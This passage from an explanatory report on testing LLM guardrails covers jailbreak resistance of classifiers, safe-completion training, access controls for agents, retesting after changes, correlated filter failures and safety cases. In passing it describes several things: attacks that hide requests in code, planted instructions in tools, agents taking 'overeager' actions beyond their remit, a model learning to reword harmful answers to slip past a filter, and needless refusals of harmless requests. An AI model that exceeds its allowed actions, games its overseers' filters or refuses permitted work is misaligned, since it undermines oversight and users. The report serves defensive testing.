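The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker still. If the final system were as vulnerable per query as the earlier design, a result at least this favourable would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The designs also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, which is encouraging. But with a lot of effort and automated tools, expert attackers outside the reward programme found some for the design that used a low-compute classifier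 before the exchange classifier.

Most companies couldn't repeat this work. Anthropic controls the model, had hundreds of people attack the system and concentrated on a few extreme dangers. A customer of a closed model can't read its activations, so it can't use the probe. The probe also gives up some of the independence that GovTech values, because Anthropic would have to train a new one for each new model. Other teams can still copy two of the ideas: showing the filter the prompt together with the answer, and running the filter that needs more compute only on exchanges that a lighter one flags as suspicious.

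### Model first

A filter can block an answer but usually can't write a better one, whereas the model can give the safe part and leave out the rest. The model also reads the whole conversation, the system prompt and any retrieved documents, while a filter may see only one message. Anthropic's exchange classifier reduces the model's advantage in context, but not its advantage in giving partial answers.

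*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, argues that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes it depend too much on how a request sounds. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model received two questions about setting off fireworks material with an electric circuit. Both asked for the same information, but o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded more suspicious.

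Under their method, which they call safe completion, the model earns a reward for each training answer:

**reward = helpfulness × safety**

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A full set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles, leaves out the dangerous details and suggests a safer source might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the most useful answer the policy allows.

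Yuan and colleagues tested this on two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 real user prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of the answers safe with the new method and 87% with the old one. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the old model's 30%, with the rest tied. The share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower with the new method.

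The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On prompts about biological dangers, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the new method. But GPT-5 was also more capable than o3 and differed from it in many other ways, so the new method may not explain the whole difference. In the controlled comparison, automated graders found a small increase in unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illicit activities, though Yuan and colleagues think these answers were less severe.

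This is good evidence that changing the model can make answers both safer and more useful, which a filter can rarely do. But it doesn't justify dropping the filter, because reviewers still judged about a tenth of the new model's answers unsafe, and the prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT users, not persistent attackers. OpenAI also ran the study itself, although it recruited outside reviewers for the human comparison.

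Others have looked for less drastic changes to the model's behaviour. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but tries to make the model explain its refusals and offer alternatives.

Only a model's owner can train it this way, so for most teams "model first" means choosing a better model or writing a better system prompt. This approach makes most sense when users often ask questions that deserve a partial answer, as they do with the subsidy chatbot.

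### Limits on access first

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language model security, objects to suppliers who boast that their filters catch 95% of attacks. In web security, he says, 95% is "very much a failing grade", because attackers will look for whatever gets through. *AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (nate, 2026) quotes this remark and argues that teams should rely first on controls that don't have to recognise an attack. The post appeared on the blog of Zuplo, a company that sells access controls.

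The post lists four such controls. The system checks who is making each request and which agent is acting for them. A digital pass issued for one server doesn't work on another. The agent can use only the tools the developer has exposed to it, and data can leave only by approved routes. If an attacker persuades an agent to send a file to an outside server, the network blocks the connection regardless of the prompt.

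Anthropic's own figures support this view for agents. The attack rates given earlier show that persistence helps attackers even against well-defended models. nate also cites Anthropic's finding that the auto mode in its coding tool, Claude Code, let through about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent did more than it should have. That error rate would be alarming if auto mode were the only safeguard for a company's live database.

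These controls have limits that a sales pitch is likely to play down. nate claims they work as well on the millionth attempt as on the first, but this is true only of actions that the rules forbid, and only if someone has set them up correctly. An agent that needs to email customers can still send one customer's details to another. A rule that permits email to customers would allow this, though a filter might catch it.

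For agents that can spend money, delete files or send out private data, limiting access should still come first. It can be done in hours, a customer who rents the model can do it, and it reduces the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet. It does much less for an application that can do harm only through what it tells people. The subsidy chatbot has no tools to remove, and deleting every mention of medicines from its database wouldn't erase what the model learned about doses in training.

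## Retesting after the guardrail or the model changes

After choosing a fix, a team has to retest the whole application, including the parts it didn't change. A new model produces different failures for the guardrail to catch, and a new guardrail can expose faults in an unchanged model.

### A safer model in a less safe application

Suppose a team replaces model A with model B and keeps the same input filter. It sends both models the same 1,000 harmful requests.

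| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the model complies with | 100 | 50 |
| Of those, requests the filter catches | 80 | 20 |
| Of those, requests the filter misses | 20 | 30 |
| Conditional miss rate | 20% | 60% |
| Residual failure rate | 2% | 3% |

Model B complies with half as many harmful requests as model A, yet users receive 30 harmful answers instead of 20.

The filter in this example blocks plainly worded requests but misses disguised ones, such as a question hidden in a block of code. B's developers trained it mostly on plain requests, so it complies with 60 fewer of these than A did. Users see no benefit, because the filter was already blocking those requests. But B also answers 10 more disguised requests than A, perhaps because it is better at working out what they mean, and the filter lets them all through.

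Refusing more of the plain requests can't by itself make the application worse. If that were the only change, B would comply with 40 requests and the filter would still miss 20 of them. The conditional miss rate would rise from 20% to 50% with no extra harm to users. The team should therefore judge the change by the residual failure rate, which also accounts for how often the model complies.

Testing the parts separately would not reveal the problem, which shows up only when both models are tested with the filter. In separate tests, the model's compliance rate has halved, and the filter's recall on the 1,000 requests is unchanged because its input is the same text.

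The team should also save the result for each request. If all 20 requests that got through with A also get through with B, then the result got worse for 10 requests and better for none, which would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. If none of those 20 are among the 30 that get through with B, a difference at least this large would happen by chance about 20% of the time.

These figures are invented. Researchers have measured some of the effects behind them, but others are still only plausible arguments.

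### Faults that a guardrail hides

A good guardrail can make a weak model look safe. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Vicuna-7B, an older open model, with no safeguard and with each of seven safeguards separately. Their main attack succeeded 74% of the time on the unprotected model and 3% when a guard model screened it. With any one of the other six safeguards, it succeeded 65% to 75% of the time.

A team that tested only all seven safeguards together could easily have credited the result to all of them, or to the model itself. If it then dropped the guard model to save money, it would lose the safeguard that provided nearly all the protection. The model's weakness can also resurface while the guard is still running, since the other attack mentioned earlier got past the guard far more often.

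To avoid this surprise, the team can test each new model with the filters off and set a separate limit for that result. IMDA allows a team to relax a pass mark if another safeguard reduces the risk. That is reasonable, but the team should record which safeguard justified the change, because the relaxed mark is no longer justified if someone removes that safeguard.

False alarms can stay hidden in a similar way. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated a false refusal rate of 60% for their full stack from tests of the individual safeguards, but the assembled stack's rate was 83%. They also point out that the same safeguards in a different order make a different system, so even reordering them calls for a new end-to-end test.

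### New answers for an old output filter

Changing the model affects the results of some guardrails but not others. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their Vicuna tests on Llama 2, which refuses harmful requests more reliably. Three of the five safeguards that could block a prompt had identical block rates with both models, because their only input was the prompt. A probe that used the model's internal activations blocked none of the main attack's prompts on Vicuna but 49% on Llama 2. A team that uses such a probe has to retest it on every new model.

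An output filter also needs a new test, because it checks the new model's answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* gives some evidence of how much a change of model can matter. The study collected answers from eight models to the same 6,795 harmful questions, then counted how often adding retrieved documents to a guardrail's input changed its verdict on an answer.

The results varied widely with the model that wrote the answers, and the guardrails didn't all find the same model's answers difficult. Llama Guard 2 and 4 changed their verdicts least often on answers from Google's Gemma 7B, while gpt-oss-20b changed its verdicts most often on those answers. The study measured consistency rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show which models' harmful answers the filters missed most. (A filter that calls everything safe would never change its verdict.)

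*ExpGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for specialised fields, provides more indirect evidence. Its developers replaced the 7-billion-parameter model that had written answers for their training data with a newer 24-billion-parameter model. The resulting guard model did better on their own specialised test but slightly worse on public benchmarks. The developers suggest this is because many public benchmarks contain answers from older or smaller models, whose style is closer to that of the original model.

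The experiment doesn't prove that explanation, because the newer model's answers differed in quality as well as style. But if the explanation is right, a filter's score on a public benchmark may be a poor guide to how it handles a current model's answers.

A model's safety training could cause a similar shift. A model trained to give partial answers, as OpenAI's has been, may write fewer complete sets of dangerous instructions and more answers that stop just short of them. A developer who tuned the output filter on full compliance and flat refusals might have included very few examples in between. This is plausible, but the developer would need to test it on the application's own answers.

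The direct test is to measure the filter's conditional miss rate again on harmful answers from the new model. A safe model may produce very few. If the filter catches 10 of 12, its recall for that model could be between about 55% and 95%, so the team may need to write harder prompts to collect more harmful answers.

### A filter with little left to do

After a switch to a better model, a filter's main remaining effect can also be to block harmless requests. In the four-configuration example earlier, the input filter prevented 80 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests and blocked 150 of every 10,000 harmless requests that the model would otherwise have answered. Suppose the application receives 100,000 messages, of which 500 are harmful. The filter then prevents 40 harmful answers and stops about 1,490 harmless requests from being answered, or about 37 for each harmful answer it prevents.

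Suppose a new model complies with only 5 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and the filter catches 4 of those. In the same traffic, the filter now prevents 2 harmful answers. If the new model is no more cautious with harmless requests, the filter still blocks about 1,490 of them, or nearly 750 for each harmful answer it prevents.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that one safeguard's benefit disappeared with a better model. The safeguard sent the model several slightly scrambled copies of each prompt and took a vote on the results. On Vicuna, it reduced successful attacks from 74% to 65%. On Llama 2, it did not reduce them in a comparison that used the same prompts with and without the safeguard, but so few attacks succeeded there that a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

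Such a filter may still be worth keeping. If it screens for mild content, the team could raise the threshold or switch the filter to log-only mode, which keeps it ready in case a later model is worse. If it screens for instructions on making a weapon, preventing one harmful answer may still justify hundreds of false alarms.

### When the model and the guardrail fail together

Similar training data could plausibly give a model and its guardrail the same blind spots, as suggested earlier, but the available measurements mostly compare guardrails with each other and don't isolate training data as the cause.

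Yang gives a useful way to express how much two guardrails overlap:

**equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)**

Here g is the geometric mean of the guardrails' separate miss rates, which for two guardrails is the square root of their product. Two guardrails count as 2 layers if their errors are independent, and as 1 if they have equal miss rates and always miss the same items. The two judges described earlier, with separate miss rates of 10.5% and a joint rate of 5.2%, count as about 1.3 layers.

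Pairs of language-model judges from one supplier were worth between 1.21 and 1.32 layers. Pairs from different suppliers were worth only slightly more, between 1.31 and 1.43. A set of fixed rules paired with one judge was worth between 1.80 and 2.13. Buying a second judge from another supplier may therefore not give a team an independent check.

Yang estimates that hard cases account for 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on the method, but didn't test whether shared training data caused the rest.

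Alotaibi and Ahmed show why the overlap between safeguards' failures should be compared with a baseline. They ran the same attack several times on the unprotected model and found that it succeeded on similar requests each time, with an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. For pairs that didn't include the guard model, controlling for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the association. Two safeguards can therefore seem to share a weakness just because the attack works better on some requests than on others.

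Using the guardrail to train the model could make the guardrail less effective at catching the harmful answers that remain. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the output filter catches 80. The developer then trains the model to avoid every answer the filter flags. If the training works perfectly and changes nothing else, the model will still give the other 20, and the filter will catch none of them.

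Users would receive 20 harmful answers both before and after the training. But the filter would no longer work as a second check, and a team that counted only flagged answers would see the total fall from 80 to zero and think it had solved the problem. The training could also teach the model to reword harmful answers so that the filter misses them, since the reworded answers would earn the same reward as safe ones.

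This example is an argument and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs, but it is still a good reason to keep at least one classifier out of training and to have people label a sample of the answers the filter allows.

### How repeated testing inflates a score

A held-out set becomes less trustworthy each time its results influence the next change. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a filter, each with a true recall of 90%, and tests them all on the same 150 harmful items. If the versions' scores vary independently, the best will score about 94% by luck. If the versions make similar mistakes, their scores will vary less and the inflation will be smaller.

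Patching individual misses inflates a guardrail's score when the same test is reused. If a filter misses 20 of 200 test items and a developer adds a rule for each, it will score 100% on the next run, though its recall on new items may have hardly changed.

Statisticians began to study this problem formally in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated it on pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, and held out half of them.

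They then selected 500 measurements that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined them into a simple classifier. No classifier can beat 50% on random labels, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out set. The score was inflated because they had used that set both to choose the measurements and to judge the result.

Their remedy, called a reusable holdout, limits what the analyst learns from each test. A program compares the training result with the held-out result. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise it returns the held-out figure with random noise added, and it stops answering after a set number of such cases. In the experiment, this prevented the false 63% result, although the reported accuracy could be off by up to four percentage points.

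Few guardrail teams have 10,000 held-out items, so the exact method is rarely practical. A related result from Dwork and colleagues is easier to use. If all the earlier results from a held-out set can be recorded in k bits, the chance that the next test gives a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be on fresh data.

A pass or fail result has two possible values, so reporting five of them can multiply the chance that a test misleads the team by at most 32. A test that would mislead the team 0.1% of the time on fresh data could then do so at most 3.2% of the time. An exact score on 200 items has 201 possible values, so after five exact scores the multiplier is over 300 billion and the limit guarantees nothing. These are worst cases and the real increase is usually much smaller, but they are a good reason to report only a pass or fail.

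Somebody outside the team should keep the held-out set, open it only before a release, and record each use. If developers need to see the items the guardrail got wrong, those items should move to the development set and new ones should replace them.

Each round should also include fresh items, such as recent user complaints, new red-team prompts and newly labelled traffic. These may be harder than the old items, so a lower score doesn't prove the application has got worse. The team should run the old and new versions on the same fresh items and compare the results.

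### What to rerun after each change

A small change doesn't need every test, but a change to one component can require a new test of another.

| What changed | What to run | What teams may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Recall and false alarms recalculated from saved scores, then the held-out set and a short end-to-end test | Each category may need its own check |
| Filter | Harmful and harmless items on the filter alone, the application with and without it, an adaptive attack, and checks for outages, streaming and long text | An old threshold may not suit the new filter's scores |
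| System prompt | The full end-to-end set, the model and prompt without retrieved passages or earlier messages, and the output filter on new answers | A filter that compares requests with the system prompt will also behave differently |
| Model version | Everything except the isolated test of an input filter that reads only the prompt | A filter that reads the model's activations needs a new test |
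| Tools or data sources | Planted instructions in each new source, the log of tool calls, and the filters on the new kind of content | A new route may skip the filters |
| Nothing that the team knows of | A small fixed set and a fresh sample of traffic, on a regular schedule | The supplier or the users may have changed |

Every end-to-end test should include harmless requests, since a stricter system prompt can also cause needless refusals. IMDA recommends rerunning the full test set after a prompt change because of such side effects.

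IMDA lists three occasions for retesting. For a scheduled review, it suggests running a small, targeted part of the original test set. If user feedback reveals a gap, the team may need to update the test set. After a significant change, such as a new feature, model, system prompt or integration, the team should repeat the original tests.

That list doesn't name guardrails, but replacing one is clearly a significant change. A significant change calls for repeating the original tests, so the team can compare versions, and for adding new ones, to check whether the team has merely learned to pass the old ones.

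Test results can also become outdated when people use the software differently, even if the software itself hasn't changed. The Association of Banks in Singapore lists "model degradation from unexpected use" among the main risks for banks, and monitoring and validation among the safeguards. Suppose a bank tests a summarising tool on loan documents, then staff start giving it transcripts of customer calls. The filters now receive slang, complaints and personal details that weren't in the test set, so the bank should label a sample of transcripts and test again.

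A team can use a small fixed test set to detect a supplier's unannounced update, but only if it knows how much the verdicts normally vary. Yang collected a judge's verdicts on 1,119 actions and compared them with an earlier collection. Both were recorded under the name Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge missed 58 forbidden actions in the earlier collection and 59 in the later one, but only 81% of its individual verdicts matched.

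The instructions and the number of actions per call had changed between the two collections, which may explain much of the difference. A team should run its fixed test set several times with nothing changed to see how many verdicts usually differ between runs, then investigate if many more differ after a change.

### Keeping the pass mark honest

IMDA advises teams to document any change to a pass mark so that they don't "quietly" change it to get a pass. IMDA also asks for evidence, which may support a stricter mark if the failures are worse than expected.

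The rule for counting errors should be treated like the pass mark, because changing either can change whether a guardrail passes. Some of Yang's judges could send an action to a person for review. One judge missed 1.4% of forbidden actions if sending them to review counted as catching them, and 9.8% if it didn't. Only the second figure is meaningful for an application with no reviewers.

IMDA also suggests that a new version should be at least as safe as the previous one. This is a sensible minimum, but small declines can accumulate. If recall on 200 items falls from 92% to 90%, the four-item difference could easily be due to chance, but five such declines would bring recall down to 82%. The team should therefore compare each release with a fixed reference version as well as the previous one.

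A pass mark alone can let serious failures through. According to IMDA, Litmus, a GovTech service for testing government chatbots, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. Even when a chatbot passes, a single piece of harmful specialised advice still requires investigation and a fix. The subsidy chatbot could likewise have an overall pass mark and a separate rule for dangerous advice about medicines.

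### Tying test results to decisions

A pass mark is most useful if the team has already decided what to do when the application fails. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped write, shows in detail how to connect a pass mark to that decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example covers an imaginary AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

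The developer first measures how long skilled testers need to get past the safeguards. It tests some safeguards separately and then combines the results. For example, testers keep their accounts during the main test, but the developer adds the time needed to get a new account each time the system would have banned them.

The developer then estimates how many people would give up because of the extra time. The calculation is:

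**annual risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success**

Suppose 100 people a year attempt something that takes 40 days with an unguarded assistant, and everyone who persists long enough succeeds. If 20 of them would persist for 40 days, 20 succeed. If the safeguards add 30 days and only 5 people would persist for 70, 5 succeed. If 2 would succeed with no assistant, the guarded assistant adds 3 successes a year.

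Suppose a new jailbreak cuts the extra time from 30 days to 5, and 17 people would persist for 45 days. The assistant then adds 15 successes. If the developer had set a limit of 5 added successes, it would have to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that limits on estimated risk allow transparent decisions about release and access, and presents the method as one of several possible approaches. Clymer and colleagues set out three policies to support the method: the developer doesn't release an assistant whose estimated risk is above the limit, keeps testing after release, and corrects a deployment within a month when its risk is heading over the limit.

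The choice of a month is arbitrary. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to reach the limit after the safeguards failed completely, which would leave enough time to respond. But they call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and admit that a month would be too slow for harm that takes only days.

The case also requires the tested safeguards to be no stronger than the real ones, which can be hard to ensure. In the example, the imaginary developer fixes newly found jailbreaks more often during the test than after release, which could make the safeguards look too strong. The argument therefore depends on experts' judgement that novices gain nothing extra from successful requests beyond the third each day.

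The developer trains on the testers' prompts only to fix jailbreaks, so that the safeguards don't become specialised against those testers. It adds the fixes to the training data of both the model and its classifiers. This fixes known jailbreaks quickly, but it could leave the model and classifiers with the same weakness against a new variation.

An ordinary application team can leave out the estimates of attackers' persistence and keep the agreed actions. For dose advice from the subsidy chatbot, the team might agree on these:

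| Result on requests for dose advice | Agreed action |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers to fewer than 0.5% | Release, and test again next month |
| Harmful answers to 0.5% to 2% | Hold the new version and fix it within a week |
| Harmful answers to more than 2%, or any answer telling a user to stop an essential medicine | Switch off answers about medicines the same day and refer users to a pharmacist |

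To show with 95% confidence that the true rate of harmful answers is below 0.5%, the team would need to test about 600 dose requests and get no harmful answers. It also has to test the configuration that users will receive.

Taking a month to respond would be far too slow for this chatbot because one wrong answer could hurt someone. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response before release. The team could practise by switching off answers about medicines on a copy of the application and timing how long that takes.
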